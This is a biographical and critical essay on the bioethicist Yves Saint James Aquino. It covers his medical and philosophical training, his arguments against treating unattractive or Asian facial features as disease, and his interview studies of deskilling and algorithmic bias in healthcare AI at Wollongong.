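# Yves Saint James Aquino: his training, his bioethics and his research on healthcare AI

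## How did Aquino train in medicine, philosophy and bioethics?

Yves Saint James Aquino is a physician and philosopher who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence in healthcare. He is a research fellow at the University of Wollongong's Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values (ACHEEV).

Aquino works in empirical bioethics and the philosophy of medicine, according to *UOW Agora Speaker Series* (Walsh, 2025), a notice for one of his talks. *KU Leuven Master of Bioethics*, a course description from the Belgian university where he did part of his training, defines bioethics as dealing with questions of value in health care, public health and biomedical research. A bioethicist might ask when a doctor may override a patient's refusal of treatment, or who should get a scarce organ. Empirical bioethics combines ethical argument with evidence about what people think and do,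 for example from interviews.

Philosophers of medicine study the basic concepts that doctors use. They ask what makes a condition a disease and what medicine is for. Naturalists, who hold that biological facts can settle whether something is a disease, have long disagreed with normativists, who hold that the word always carries a value judgement. Aquino later applied both positions to cosmetic surgery in the article *Pathologizing Ugliness*.

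The fullest account of Aquino's training is a curriculum vitae he wrote in October 2019, shortly after finishing his doctorate. Macquarie University's records confirm the two degrees he took there and the dates he gives for them, and a journal article supports the European master's he lists. The evidence for the two Philippine degrees comes from Aquino himself, in the CV and in a short profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The CV appears to contain at least one mistake, since its list of grants dates a philosophy conference in Hobart to November 2017 and its list of talks dates it to November 2018.

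### Philosophy and medicine in the Philippines, 2000–2013

Aquino studied philosophy first, at the Diliman campus of the University of the Philippines in Quezon City. He was there from 2000 to 2004 and graduated cum laude with a Bachelor of Arts. His first recorded contact with bioethics came in 2001, when he worked as a research assistant at the Asian Social Institute in Manila. He answered emails and phone calls and helped to organise that year's Asian Bioethics Conference.

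He then studied medicine from 2004 to 2009 at the University of the Philippines and its teaching hospital, the Philippine General Hospital in Manila. Medicine is a graduate course in the Philippines, so students already have a first degree in another subject. In his first year he joined a team that tested whether virgin coconut oil helps wounds heal in golden Syrian hamsters, the only laboratory science on the CV. He was also president of the debating society at the university's Manila campus and then, in 2007–2008, of the Philippine Debate Union.

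Aquino says he received his Philippine physician's licence in 2009. To practise there, doctors must pass the national Physician Licensure Examination (GMA Network, 2009). His CV lists no post as a practising doctor after that, and his first job after medical school was in publishing.

From 2010 to 2013, Aquino was a medical editor at UBM Medica in Makati, Metro Manila. The company published magazines for doctors and the general public, including *HealthToday*, *MOMStoday*, *Pharmacy Today* and *Medical Tribune*. He reported from specialist conferences and interviewed experts about clinical practice and public health. He also assigned work, set deadlines, trained new writers and dealt with the editorial team in Singapore, and he helped the marketing staff write project proposals for pharmaceutical companies. A few years later, he analysed medical marketing critically in one of his theses.

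### The European master's in bioethics, 2013–2014

Aquino left publishing for the Erasmus Mundus Master of Science in Bioethics, a one-year degree that KU Leuven in Belgium, Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Padua in Italy ran together. Students spent a third of the year at each university. "Erasmus Mundus" is the European Commission's label for joint master's programmes like this one, and a Commission agency paid his fees, travel and living costs.

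The teaching drew more on European philosophical and theological traditions, such as phenomenology (the close description of lived experience), than on the analytical style of applied ethics common in English-speaking countries. Students acted as ethics committee members in mock deliberations and visited hospitals and research institutes. The programme also introduced them to empirical bioethics, qualitative methods and systematic literature review. More than 250 people graduated before the joint programme closed in 2016, including 92 with a professional background in medicine and 31 with one in philosophy. Aquino had a background in both. His fellow students elected him as their representative to the programme's teaching commission, and he graduated summa cum laude with the prize for best thesis.

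Norbert Steinkamp of Radboud University supervised that thesis, a literature review on facial cosmetic surgery among East Asians. The programme allowed students to write a paper for publication instead of a thesis. Aquino's CV calls his work a thesis, but he and Steinkamp also published it under the same title.

Aquino and Steinkamp (2016) explain in *Borrowed beauty?* that they wanted to combine a systematic review with a narrative one. A systematic review fixes its search terms and inclusion rules in advance so that others can repeat it, but it can miss how a debate developed. A narrative review follows the debate and interprets it, but it can be subjective.

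In March 2014 they searched databases including PubMed, Philosopher's Index and Web of Science for combinations of terms such as "cosmetic surgery", "ethics" and "Asia*", then traced citations backwards and forwards through Google Scholar. They found 108 articles that looked relevant, or 54 after removing duplicates. They excluded eight that were not peer-reviewed, dealt with non-Asian populations or were not in English, and another 15 that lacked relevance or depth. They sorted the remaining 31 by type of contribution to the ethical debate: nine overviews, eight reviews, twelve reflective pieces and two pieces of expert advice.

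The early steps are easy to repeat, but the last cut is harder because two readers could disagree about which articles have enough depth. That cut removed almost a third of the remaining articles. Aquino and Steinkamp acknowledged that they missed local scholarship in Korean, Chinese and Japanese by reading only English, and that the articles they found contained little about surgeons or male patients. They also noticed that philosophers and bioethicists had contributed rather little directly to the debate, a gap Aquino spent the next five years working on.

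### Two research degrees at Macquarie University, 2015–2019

Aquino studied at Macquarie University in Sydney on a scholarship for international students, which covered part of a Master of Research and then up to three years of a doctorate. Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist in the philosophy department, supervised both theses.

Aquino's Master of Research, which he completed in 2015, was about medicalisation, the process by which people come to describe and treat something as a medical problem that they did not previously see as one. Baldness and childbirth are common examples. The word is not necessarily a criticism. Epilepsy, for example, was once a matter for priests, and few people object to doctors treating it now. Each case has to be argued on its own merits, and Aquino studied surgery on facial features that mark people as Asian, above all the eyelids.

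According to Macquarie's record, Aquino's thesis, *Medicalisation of Asian features in cosmetic surgery* (2015), has three chapters. He analysed the concept of medicalisation in the first, examined the websites of cosmetic surgery clinics in the second, and assessed the ethics of what he had found in the third. He chose websites hosted in South Korea and Australia because both countries had growing numbers of clinics for Asian clients.

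He studied the websites using content analysis, which involves systematically recording the words and themes that recur in a body of text and looking for patterns in them. He reported that the clinics used a scientific and medical style of presentation that turned racial features into medical concerns. Content analysis can show how clinics present themselves, but not what surgeons privately believe or how readers interpret the websites. The library's entry labels the work a "theoretical thesis", which overlooks the evidence in the middle chapter. The thesis was already empirical bioethics, because it followed that evidence with ethical argument in the next chapter.

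The thesis earned a high distinction, and its examiners, Justin Oakley of Monash University and Paul Schotsmans of KU Leuven, asked for no corrections. Aquino and Steinkamp also thank both examiners for guidance on their review. Two years after the thesis, Aquino published an article on the same subject, *“Big eye” surgery*, in the journal *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*.

For his doctorate, from 2016 to 2019, he widened his subject from Asian features to unattractive features in general. Jean-Philippe Deranty, also a philosopher at Macquarie, joined Rogers as second supervisor. In *Pathologising ugliness*, Aquino (2019) used the title phrase for a kind of medicalisation in which people use the language of disease and the procedures of medicine to present undesirable looks as conditions that need treatment.

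This time he gathered no new data. The first four of the six chapters are conceptual analysis. He set out competing philosophical accounts of health, disease, beauty and ugliness, and looked for places where norms of health and norms of beauty overlap. One chapter deals with naturalist accounts and biological norms, the next with normativist accounts and social norms, and the fourth with the norms of medicine. He drew on philosophy, the history of medicine, and feminist, race and disability studies.

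The last two chapters are ethical analysis. Aquino judged the practice of treating ugliness as disease against the proper goals of medicine set out by the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan, and concluded that it undermines them. This conclusion depends on Callahan's goals, so a reader who thinks that medicine may properly aim at more than Callahan allowed has less reason to accept it.

Three external examiners read the thesis: Jan Helge Solbakk of the University of Oslo, Michael Loughlin of the University of West London and Ian Kerridge of the University of Sydney. According to Aquino, they too asked for no corrections. Macquarie awarded the degree in 2019, and he spoke at the Faculty of Arts graduation that September.

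### Teaching and work for the ethics centre

Much of his other work at Macquarie was for its Research Centre for Agency, Values and Ethics (CAVE). As a doctoral student, he planned a one-day workshop there on his own subject. Aquino (2017), in *CAVE Workshop*, announced it for 19 March 2018 and said he wanted to examine how norms of gender, race and able-bodiedness merge when medicine frames ugliness as a disorder.

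The speakers included Anand Deva, a plastic surgeon, Isabel Karpin from law, Robert Sinnerbrink from philosophy and Joanna Elfving-Hwang from Asian studies. Elfving-Hwang's work on cosmetic surgery in South Korea had been one of the main sources for *Borrowed beauty?*. Aquino also spoke, on the conflict between cosmetic surgery and the goals of medicine. He says in his CV that he organised the day alone, with money from the centre. That August he spoke on the subject at a European conference on the philosophy of medicine in Lisbon. Macquarie's record of the talk, *Pathologising Ugliness* (Aquino, 2018), names the same event as his CV.

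In 2018 he also became the centre's administrator, under the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie. He organised seminars and conferences, managed the budget, arranged travel for speakers and ran the website. In 2016 and 2017 he had worked as a research assistant to Rogers, checking references, planning budgets for grant applications and searching the literature for new research questions. He returned to that job in 2019.

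He also began teaching at university in 2019. He tutored in four undergraduate courses: human nature, critical thinking, bioethics and biotechnology, and a course called Evolution, Mind and Culture. He also lectured in the human nature course and in Evolution, Mind and Culture, which he ran. All but the bioethics course drew on the general philosophy he had started with in Quezon City.

When Aquino wrote the CV, he was doing all this at once, while also maintaining the website for Deranty's research project on work and helping to edit the *Australasian Philosophical Review*. He had published two journal articles and had two more under review, all about cosmetic surgery. The CV does not mention artificial intelligence, which he began working on in his next post, a research fellowship at Wollongong on a project led by Stacy Carter.

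## What did his early work argue about medicine and appearance?

In his early publications, Aquino argues that surgeons have no sound medical basis for describing a healthy face as a medical problem, and that doing so causes harm even when the patient wants the operation. He first developed this argument about surgery on Asian eyelids, then extended it to unattractive features in general.

### Surgery on Asian eyelids

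Many East Asians have no crease in the upper eyelid. Surgeons call this a single eyelid, and they can make it a "double" one through eyelid surgery (blepharoplasty) that creates a fold. In *"Big eye" surgery*, Aquino cites an industry survey that counted more than 1.4 million eyelid operations worldwide in 2014, with Japan ranked second and South Korea fourth.

Aquino and Steinkamp thought it too simple to say, as critics often do, that women in China, Japan or Korea have cosmetic surgery to look Western. Eugenia Kaw made that argument in 1993 in a study of Asian-American women, and later writers applied it to women in Asia. A Japanese surgeon called Mikamo developed a double-eyelid operation in 1896, and some Chinese hospitals advertise double eyelids as a form of "Oriental beauty". Koreans have separate terms for "marriage cosmetic surgery" and "employment cosmetic surgery", and some Korean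 parents pay for an operation as a graduation present.

Aquino and Steinkamp concluded that the debate relied on an overly individualistic idea of identity. A woman may decide on surgery as a daughter, a future wife or a job applicant, and the people around her help shape what she wants. The pressure comes from both Western and local ideals. Aquino and Steinkamp therefore thought it better to ask whether social pressure to meet a beauty standard is oppressive, wherever the standard comes from.

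Aquino and Steinkamp also called identity "transformational", meaning that a woman may actively choose surgery to become more modern. This is harder to accept, because an active choice is difficult to tell from giving in to pressure when employers expect a certain kind of face. They partly recognized this problem, and said that any gain in status had to be weighed against inequality and patriarchy.

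A year later, Aquino looked at how the clinics describe the operation and distinguished two forms of medicalisation. In the treatment form, the surgeon presents the single eyelid as a defect and the operation as its remedy. In the enhancement form, the surgeon accepts that the eyelid is normal but offers to improve it.

The Plastic Surgery Sydney website, an example of the treatment form, listed three "problems" with Asian eyelids: the single crease, "excess skin" at the inner corner of the eye, and puffiness. Kaw had found similar language among American surgeons, who used terms such as "lack of", "flat" and "dull" to describe Asian eyes. All of these descriptions are comparisons, since a surgeon would say an eyelid lacks a crease only if they already thought of a creased eyelid as normal.

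Korean clinics tended towards enhancement, and some presented their ideal as universal. Wonjin Aesthetic Surgery Clinic cited the "golden ratio", a proportion often associated with classical art, and gave 30 to 34 millimetres as the ideal length of an eye and of the gap between the eyes. Surgeons who defend the operation as non-Western often say that half of all Asians have double eyelids. Aquino and Steinkamp had repeated that figure in their review, but in the later article Aquino added a footnote saying he could find no empirical study to support it.

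### What he thought the surgery did to patients and to medicine

Aquino worried about women's autonomy because medicine carries more authority than advertising. A woman can ignore an advertisement for make-up more easily than a surgeon who tells her, in medical language, that something is wrong with her eyes, because the surgeon makes a personal choice about her looks sound like a health need. The surgeon also becomes the expert on how she ought to look. Aquino thought this took away some of women's control over their own bodies, in a field where most patients are women.

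He also thought that specialisation made the problem worse, because surgeons who compete for patients have a reason to find new things to correct. Two Korean clinics listed "sleepy eyes", "angry eyes", "sad eyes" and "man's eyes" among the conditions they could treat, so a patient who came in about her eyelid crease might start to worry about these as well.

The evidence for that last step is weak. The one patient Aquino quotes at length is a 20-year-old woman in a video on an Australian clinic's website. She says people had mocked her eyes and she feared that looking Asian would count against her in job interviews. Her insecurity came from racism and began before any surgeon examined her. Her case supports Aquino's claim that surgeons treat a social problem as a medical one, but it does not show that they caused her distress.

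Aquino judged the practice against the four goals of medicine that Daniel Callahan set out in 1996. They are to prevent disease and injury and promote health; to relieve pain and suffering caused by maladies; to care for the sick and cure them where possible; and to help people avoid a premature death and have a peaceful one.

Aquino argued that Asian cosmetic surgery conflicts with two goals of medicine, preventing disorders and relieving suffering. In his view, surgeons who invent new eye problems add to the list of disorders and give patients new reasons to be anxious. By presenting Asian features as inferior, they also support the stereotypes that hurt their patients in the first place.

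Callahan classed cosmetic surgery among the acceptable non-medical uses of medical knowledge, because people had long accepted it, it did not threaten the general welfare and patients usually paid for it themselves. Aquino rejected all three reasons. He wrote that doctors once accepted lobotomy too, that racial discrimination is a matter of general welfare, and that a patient who pays her own bill does not cancel the effect of the practice on other people. These are good replies, but they mean that Aquino was using Callahan's list to reach a conclusion that Callahan did not share.

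The second goal raises a further difficulty because it covers suffering caused by *maladies*. The young woman in the video was certainly suffering, but whether a doctor pursuing Callahan's goals should operate on her seems to depend on whether a single eyelid is a malady, and so on what a disease is.

### Can an unattractive feature be a disease?

*Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* contrasts naturalist and normativist answers to that question. Naturalists define disease as biological dysfunction, the failure of some part of the body to do its job, while normativists hold that any definition must involve values, such as a judgement that the state is bad for the person. Others hold hybrid views, such as Jerome Wakefield, who requires both a dysfunction and some harm.

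Both camps have mostly left ugliness out of the discussion. Aquino thought this was a mistake, because surgeons already use the term "aesthetic pathology" for features that work well but depart from a standard of beauty, in contrast to "functional pathology", such as a nose that obstructs breathing. In *Pathologizing Ugliness*, he identified three different claims in the term "aesthetic pathology".

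One argument for counting ugliness as a disease is the normativist claim that it harms people. Aquino reviewed a good deal of evidence that observers tend to assume attractive people are more honest and capable, and that employers pay them more. One study found that people rated as more attractive at 15 were better off at 36 in employment, housing and income. Surgeons have long reasoned this way. In the 1930s they justified operations on prominent ears and wrinkles by saying that these could cause an "inferiority complex", a psychological diagnosis then in fashion. If harm is enough to make something a disease, ugliness could reasonably count as one.

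Another claim is that an ugly feature is dysfunctional, which sounds like naturalism. The Sydney surgeon Warwick Nettle wrote that the aesthetic function of the nose is to enhance the eyes. Aquino thought this misused the word "function". The heart's function of pumping blood does not depend on anyone's taste, whereas the nose's supposed aesthetic function depends on an arbitrary standard of beauty.

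But he also thought that naturalism could allow unattractiveness to count as a dysfunction. Christopher Boorse, the best-known naturalist, defines a function by its typical contribution to survival or reproduction. People usually need to attract a willing partner to reproduce, and good looks help. So attracting others could count as a biological function, which an unattractive person would perform badly. Philosophers usually accuse normativists of letting matters of taste into medicine, but Aquino argues that naturalists face the same criticism.

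This argument probably proves less than it seems to. On Boorse's account, a part is diseased only when it performs below the typical level for the species, and plain people are typical. At most, the argument would cover a few people whose looks are far outside the usual range, and most cosmetic surgery patients are not among them.

The last claim is that ugliness is a measurable deviation. Surgeons work with tables of facial proportions, in which the angle between the forehead and the nose should be between 115 and 130 degrees. The American surgeon Stephen Marquardt designed a "phi mask", a template based on the golden ratio that surgeons lay over a photograph of a patient's face to find its faults. Aquino cites critics who found that Marquardt had relied heavily on female fashion models, and that the mask does not fit Asian faces well. The figures are precise, but they depend on someone's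 choice of whose face to measure. Boorse's naturalism doesn't support the claim either, because he compares people with the average, while surgeons use the mask to compare them with an ideal.

Aquino's own contribution is to explain how the average and the ideal get mixed up. He calls the process a "hybridisation loop", an idea he took partly from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had described how facts and values change one another. In one half of the loop, an ideal becomes normal. Americans came to admire straight white teeth, dentists provided them, and so many people now have them that ordinary teeth look defective. The same happened with eyelids in the United States, where most people are white. Surgeons could present the Asian eyelid as a departure from the statistical norm, citing figures that put the fold about 6.5 to 7.5 millimetres above the lashes in Asians and 9 to 11 in white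 people.

In the other half, what is normal becomes an ideal. For example, most people have ten fingers, and surgeons often remove an eleventh even when it causes no trouble.

The loop is a useful description, though Aquino supports it with examples and does not test it. He also thinks it breaks down the distinction between reconstructive surgery, which repairs damage, and cosmetic surgery, which improves on a healthy body. Repairing a broken jaw is reconstructive, but once a "too prominent" jaw is also a pathology, reducing it counts as repair too. The historian Sander Gilman (2018), in *Historical Situatedness of Categories' Meanings in Medicine*, argues that the boundary between the two kinds of surgery has always shifted. If Gilman is right, Aquino needs to show that surgeons were wrong to move the boundary, not just that they moved it again.

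### Why the word "therapy" matters

He had made that case in his doctoral thesis and in a later article. In *Is ugliness a pathology?*, Aquino (2020) uses "therapeuticalization" to mean presenting a cosmetic operation as therapy.

Most ethical criticism of cosmetic surgery treats it as enhancement, meaning an intervention on someone who is not ill. Critics ask why a doctor should expose a healthy person to the risks of an operation, or why anyone else should pay for it. A surgeon who says the patient has a disease does not have to answer these questions, because treating disease is a surgeon's job. The diagnosis may also help get the operation covered by insurance. Aquino cites reports from 2003 that Dutch national insurance could cover a "tummy tuck" for a woman whose sagging abdomen made her look pregnant.

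Aquino therefore wanted a criticism that would still apply if the surgeon claimed to be treating a disease. He took the claim seriously and asked whether the surgeon was practising good medicine. To answer that, he expanded Callahan's goals of medicine to include the knowledge and skills doctors need, the standards they work to, and their duties and virtues. He called the result a "thick description" of the goals of medicine.

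In his thesis, Aquino concluded that judgements about beauty cannot support three routine medical decisions: what counts as a disease, whether a particular patient has it, and when treatment is justified. For example, a surgeon can measure the fold of an eyelid, but the measurement does not show that a low fold is a disorder. There is no agreed point at which an eye becomes "sleepy" or "sad", so two surgeons could easily disagree about the same patient. If nobody can say when the condition is present or how serious it is, it is hard to say when it justifies an operation.

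Aquino also argued that the standards of beauty behind these diagnoses are biased by sex, race and disability, and that doctors make the bias look legitimate when they adopt those standards. Women face more pressure over their looks than men do. White faces are often the norm for judging everyone else's. Doctors have also tended to see visibly disabled bodies as needing repair, even when the difference causes little trouble.

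Surgeons could, in principle, fix the technical faults by agreeing on a scale of attractiveness and training everyone to use it the same way. That wouldn't satisfy Aquino, because a reliable scale can still be racist. The argument about prejudice is therefore more important than the one about technical faults, but it is also harder to apply to cases where the bias is less obvious, such as that of a white man with a large nose.

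### If disease depends on values, why leave out severe disadvantage?

Aquino accepts that unattractive people earn less and that observers think worse of them, which opens his argument to an objection. If disease depends partly on what is bad for people, some unattractive features might count as diseases, because some people who have them seem worse off than many patients whom doctors readily treat. The philosopher Francesca Minerva has argued that psychological distress and social stigma can justify regarding some unattractive features as pathological.

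The objection concerns healthy people whose looks put them at a great disadvantage, not people with burns, injuries or congenital deformities, which reconstructive surgeons already treat.

*Limits to human enhancement* argues that on a normativist view anything can in principle become a disease, so the view cannot set limits to enhancement. Aquino therefore needs a reason not to count ugliness as a disease, and Minerva needs a reason to exclude other conditions once ugliness is counted.

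Part of Aquino's reply is that the harm comes from other people. The young woman in the video feared that employers would not hire someone with her eyes. Surgery might help her at the next interview, but employers would be just as prejudiced, and the next applicant would have another reason to have surgery. In *Pathologizing Ugliness*, he suggests that the question may be more about social justice than about where disease begins. He cites homosexuality and disability as examples of how conditions can leave the disease model for partly political reasons.

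I think that is right about where the blame lies.

 It does less for the woman herself, who has to find a job before employers change their minds.

Aquino also holds that harm is not enough. In the same article he asks whether aesthetic pathology can meet the standards that doctors expect elsewhere, such as standardised diagnostic criteria and clear indications for treatment. Quill Kukla (2022), in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?*, reaches a similar position through a different argument. Kukla thinks it is appropriate to call a condition a disease when treating it as a medical matter serves legitimate goals and the condition is also pathological by medicine's own standards. On that view, a condition that causes severe disadvantage could meet the first requirement but not the second.

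Aquino is more cautious in the 2022 article than in the thesis. He ends the article by listing three positions without choosing between them. Doctors could accept ugliness as pathological, as Minerva does. They could return to a firm distinction between cosmetic and reconstructive surgery. Or they could count a feature as pathological when it brings social harm but not when it merely departs from a norm. This third position would concede much of the objection.

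No direct published reply to Aquino on this point has turned up, but *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* offers a way around the dispute. It defends the view that promoting a patient's values is itself a legitimate goal of medicine, which would explain why doctors provide birth control and remove kidneys from living donors. A surgeon who accepted this could operate on the young woman's eyelids because the result mattered to her, without telling her that they were defective. Most of Aquino's case against the disease label would not apply to that surgeon, though the problem with employers would remain.

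## How did he come to study healthcare AI at Wollongong, and what is his role?

Aquino began studying healthcare AI by joining a project that Stacy Carter and her colleagues had designed. He became a postdoctoral research fellow at ACHEEV, the Wollongong centre that Carter directs, and interviewed doctors, software developers, regulators and others about how AI might change medicine.

### Stacy Carter and ACHEEV

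Carter worked in the New South Wales health system for a decade before taking a doctorate in public health, according to *Stacy Carter*, her author profile on The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. She also spent a dozen years in an applied ethics centre. She is the founding director of ACHEEV, which dates from January 2019. ACHEEV aims to make health systems more inclusive and democratic, according to its *Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values*.

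In practice, this often means asking members of the public what health policy should be, and giving them enough time and information to answer. In a citizens' jury, for example, they hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This is useful for new technologies, on which many people have no settled opinion, though an opinion poll would be cheaper. In 2019, about 75% of Australians said they knew about AI, but only 33% knew that doctors could use it for diagnosis, according to the University of Wollongong's *Making an Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

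Carter became interested in AI through Nehmat Houssami, a breast physician at the University of Sydney. Houssami expected breast screening programs to start using AI soon, and worried that people were asking only whether it could be done. AI appeals to screening programs because radiologists miss up to 35% of cancers at the screening stage, according to ACHEEV's *Data, artificial intelligence, and other health technologies*, and software might find some of them.

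In September 2019, Carter was leading a university-funded survey of what Australians thought about AI in health and social services. When asked for her own view of AI in healthcare, she told the University of Wollongong, "I don't have a strong opinion yet".

### "The algorithm will see you now"

Carter's next AI project, "The algorithm will see you now", was much larger. It examined the ethical, legal and social questions that arise when health services use machine learning to diagnose disease or screen people for it. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the Australian government's main funder of medical research, funded it with Ideas Grant 1181960, worth A$823,476. ACHEEV and Monash University's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* date the grant to 2020–2023, though Macquarie University's *The algorithm will see you now* gives the project's end date as December 2022.

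Machine learning is a set of approaches to AI in which a system learns patterns from data to solve a specific task, instead of following explicit rules. The project took this definition from CONSORT-AI, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials of AI. To build a system that reads mammograms, for example, developers give it many images and a goal, such as separating cancers from healthy tissue, instead of writing down everything a tumour can look like. The system then adjusts itself until it performs well enough.

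A system built this way might find patterns that no doctor has noticed, which is where the project's title comes from. Carter explained in the University of Wollongong's *Can machines see things your doctor can't?* that it might, for example, identify new subtypes of a disease that respond to different treatments.

She also had many worries. Doctors might trust a system even when it was wrong, or forget how to do the tasks it had taken over. A system trained on data from an unjust world might repeat the injustice. If a system made a mistake, it was unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the company would be responsible. It might also detect abnormalities that would never have harmed anyone, leading more people to have treatment they didn't need.

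The project had nine chief investigators, including Carter, Houssami and the bioethicist Wendy Rogers. Between them they covered ethics, law, clinical practice, public health, health economics and computer science. They concentrated on breast cancer and cardiovascular disease, where machine learning was already well developed.

To hear from different groups, they interviewed professionals, held discussion groups with people who use health services, and ran a national citizens' jury. They also ran discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can work out which differences matter most to participants. Aquino, who was not a chief investigator, interviewed the professionals.

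### The connection through Wendy Rogers

Rogers is the clearest link between Aquino's old subject and his new one. She supervised both of his Macquarie theses and employed him as a research assistant, most recently in 2019. She was also a chief investigator on Carter's project, and in 2020 she and Carter published an article in *The Breast* on AI in breast cancer care. She later co-authored Aquino's three main papers on AI.

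I infer that Aquino probably heard about the job through her. In his PhilPeople profile he names the project and its leader but doesn't explain why he changed subject. His start date is also uncertain. He was still at Macquarie when he wrote his CV in October 2019, and by May 2022 he and his colleagues had submitted a paper based on the interviews. Arranging and analysing 72 interviews takes a long time, so he probably started well before then.

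Aquino's new subject was closer to his old one than it looks. He had spent years asking whether surgeons were right to call a healthy eyelid a defect. Carter's worry about harmless abnormalities raises a similar question, since someone has to decide which of a machine's findings to call a disease, though a tiny tumour is a biological abnormality and a single eyelid is not.

His method changed more, since his earlier research had relied on texts such as journal articles and clinic websites. He had interviewed medical experts before, but as a magazine editor in Manila.

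### How the interview study worked

*Utopia versus dystopia* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) is based on the interviews and covers deskilling, the loss of skill and judgement when a technology takes over part of someone's job. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) is based on the same interviews and covers systematic errors that unfairly disadvantage some groups of patients.

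The team wanted people who helped develop, sell, introduce or regulate healthcare AI, and who knew enough to discuss its effects in their field. They advertised on Twitter and through the newsletters and mailing lists of organisations working on AI, breast screening and cardiovascular disease. They also wrote directly to experts with a public profile. Later they chose people who could fill gaps in the analysis, a technique called theoretical sampling. They looked for participants in Australia and abroad, and recruited 72.

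| Main role | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Radiologists, GPs, cardiologists | 22 |
| Regulatory experts | Policy makers, lawyers | 17 |
| Developers | Computer scientists, software engineers | 10 |
| Researchers | Academics and other professional researchers | 8 |
| Entrepreneurs | Start-up chief executives, medical officers in technology companies | 7 |
| Healthcare administrators | Screening program managers | 5 |
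| Consumer representatives | Members of health consumer organisations | 3 |

In the running text of both papers, the list of participants' roles adds up to 65 instead of 72 because it leaves out the seven entrepreneurs, though the tables include them. The categories are rough, because participants chose their own main role and most had more than one kind of expertise.

Although the project focused on breast cancer and cardiovascular disease, 54 of the 72 interview participants worked in diagnosis and screening more generally. Only ten worked on breast cancer, five of them as screening managers, and eight on cardiovascular disease. The interviews are therefore better evidence about healthcare AI in general than about either disease. They are also weak evidence about patients, since only three participants represented health consumers, but the project had discussion groups and a citizens' jury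 to provide that evidence.

Aquino did the interviews by Zoom or telephone, and they lasted between 20 and 90 minutes. They were semi-structured, so he worked from a list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. He asked how healthcare AI was developing in Australia and elsewhere, how people expected it to affect clinicians and patients, which ethical problems mattered most, and how governments should regulate it.

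He did not ask every participant every question, because some had little time and he had recruited some to answer particular questions. This makes it risky to turn the results into percentages, since a participant who said nothing about bias may not have had the chance to discuss it. The sample was also not random, so it can show the range of views among people who work with healthcare AI, but not how common each view is.

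The analysis combined two established approaches, grounded theory and the framework approach. In grounded theory, researchers develop their categories from the interviews as they go along instead of starting with a theory to test. The team used the "constructivist" version, which treats the researchers' interpretation as part of the result. In the framework approach, researchers arrange summaries and quotations in a grid to compare people and groups.

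Aquino and his colleagues first coded the transcripts by attaching labels to passages. If a radiologist predicted that junior doctors would forget how to read scans, a researcher might label the passage "deskilling". Some labels came from the existing literature on bioethics and AI, and others from what people said in the interviews. The team then wrote a memo on what each interview added, put the material into a framework, and wrote further memos on the main ideas. They did this while still interviewing people, so early answers could influence later questions. They stopped when new interviews no longer added anything important to their categories, a point called saturation.

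Aquino is the first author of both the deskilling paper and the bias paper, but the overall project was Carter's. He did the interviews and led the analysis. For the deskilling paper, he worked on the analysis with Carter, and the rest of the team gave feedback. For the bias paper, Aquino and colleagues say only that he led it "in collaboration with the research team". His judgement therefore strongly influenced the results, from the follow-up questions to the final categories, and the main check on it was discussion with colleagues.

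The bias paper describes him as "a clinician and bioethicist trained in social science research methodologies". His CV lists no job as a practising doctor, so the word "clinician" may suggest more time with patients than he has had.

The papers have two other limits. The team did not record participants' gender or race, so nobody can check whether views about bias varied with these characteristics. The interviews also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so participants discussed the future of medical AI before millions of people had put health questions to a chatbot.

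In September 2023 Aquino spoke at a seminar on researching speculative issues in health. According to ACHEEV's *News & Events*, the speakers discussed, among other things, how to use analogies when interviewing experts. One developer in Aquino's study had compared the arrival of healthcare AI to the invention of the X-ray, which eventually led to a new medical specialty.

### From interviewer to project leader

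By 2023 Aquino was also leading his own project, with university funding, on why healthcare AI often works badly for marginalised groups. He planned to examine how developers represent race and gender identity in their systems. He described the project in *UOW philosopher chosen for ABC TOP 5 Media Residency*, the University of Wollongong's announcement that he had won a place in a media training scheme for early-career researchers. The scheme gave him two weeks in August 2023 with journalists at ABC Radio National, part of Australia's public broadcaster. He said he hoped to learn how journalists choose their subjects.

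He was also researching smartphone beauty apps, returning to the subject of his doctorate. Some of these apps score faces, much as surgeons had done with templates and tables of proportions. Aquino said he wanted to examine the assumption that AI can automate judgements about beauty and bodily norms. He thought the apps were fun but could do far-reaching social harm.

In late 2025 he took this work to the annual conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law. *Algorithmic invasiveness in cosmetic surgery mobile apps* (Aquino, Rohrbach and Shih, 2025) reported a survey experiment with 464 responses. The experiment varied five features of an app: its use of personal data, beauty scoring, image enhancement, product recommendations and "virtual surgery", which shows users how they might look after an operation. Each feature could be absent, mild or highly invasive. This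 is a conjoint experiment, a method closely related to the discrete choice experiments in Carter's project.

People found the highly invasive versions less acceptable, and they objected to beauty scoring and virtual surgery even in mild form. Older adults were more accepting than younger ones, which surprised the researchers. People who tended to see their own bodies as objects to be looked at were also more accepting. That last result is a problem for leaving users to decide how far these apps should go, because the people who judge themselves most by their looks may be the least likely to object.

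Aquino has also worked outside AI. He helped manage a national citizens' jury on whether Australia should use genomic tests in newborn screening, and he led small-group discussions there, with Carter as the lead facilitator.

### His posts in 2026

ACHEEV still listed Aquino as a research fellow in 2026. He, Carter and Annette Braunack-Mayer supervised Emma Frost, who received her doctorate that year for a thesis on AI in cardiovascular diagnosis and screening. He and Chris Degeling supervise Tobias Schulz, who is studying AI, clinical authority and the informed patient. He also co-supervises students working on the ethics of RNA research and on hormonal care for older rural women.

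He also has several roles outside the university. His biography for the 2025 conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law, *Yves Saint James Aquino*, lists him as one of the editors-in-chief of the journal *Research Ethics*. He probably took on this role when the journal introduced its new co-editors in the 2024 editorial *Preparing for the next global crisis*. The following July, the journal published an article he wrote with two colleagues, *The politics of research ethics* (Haire, Aquino and Williams, 2025).

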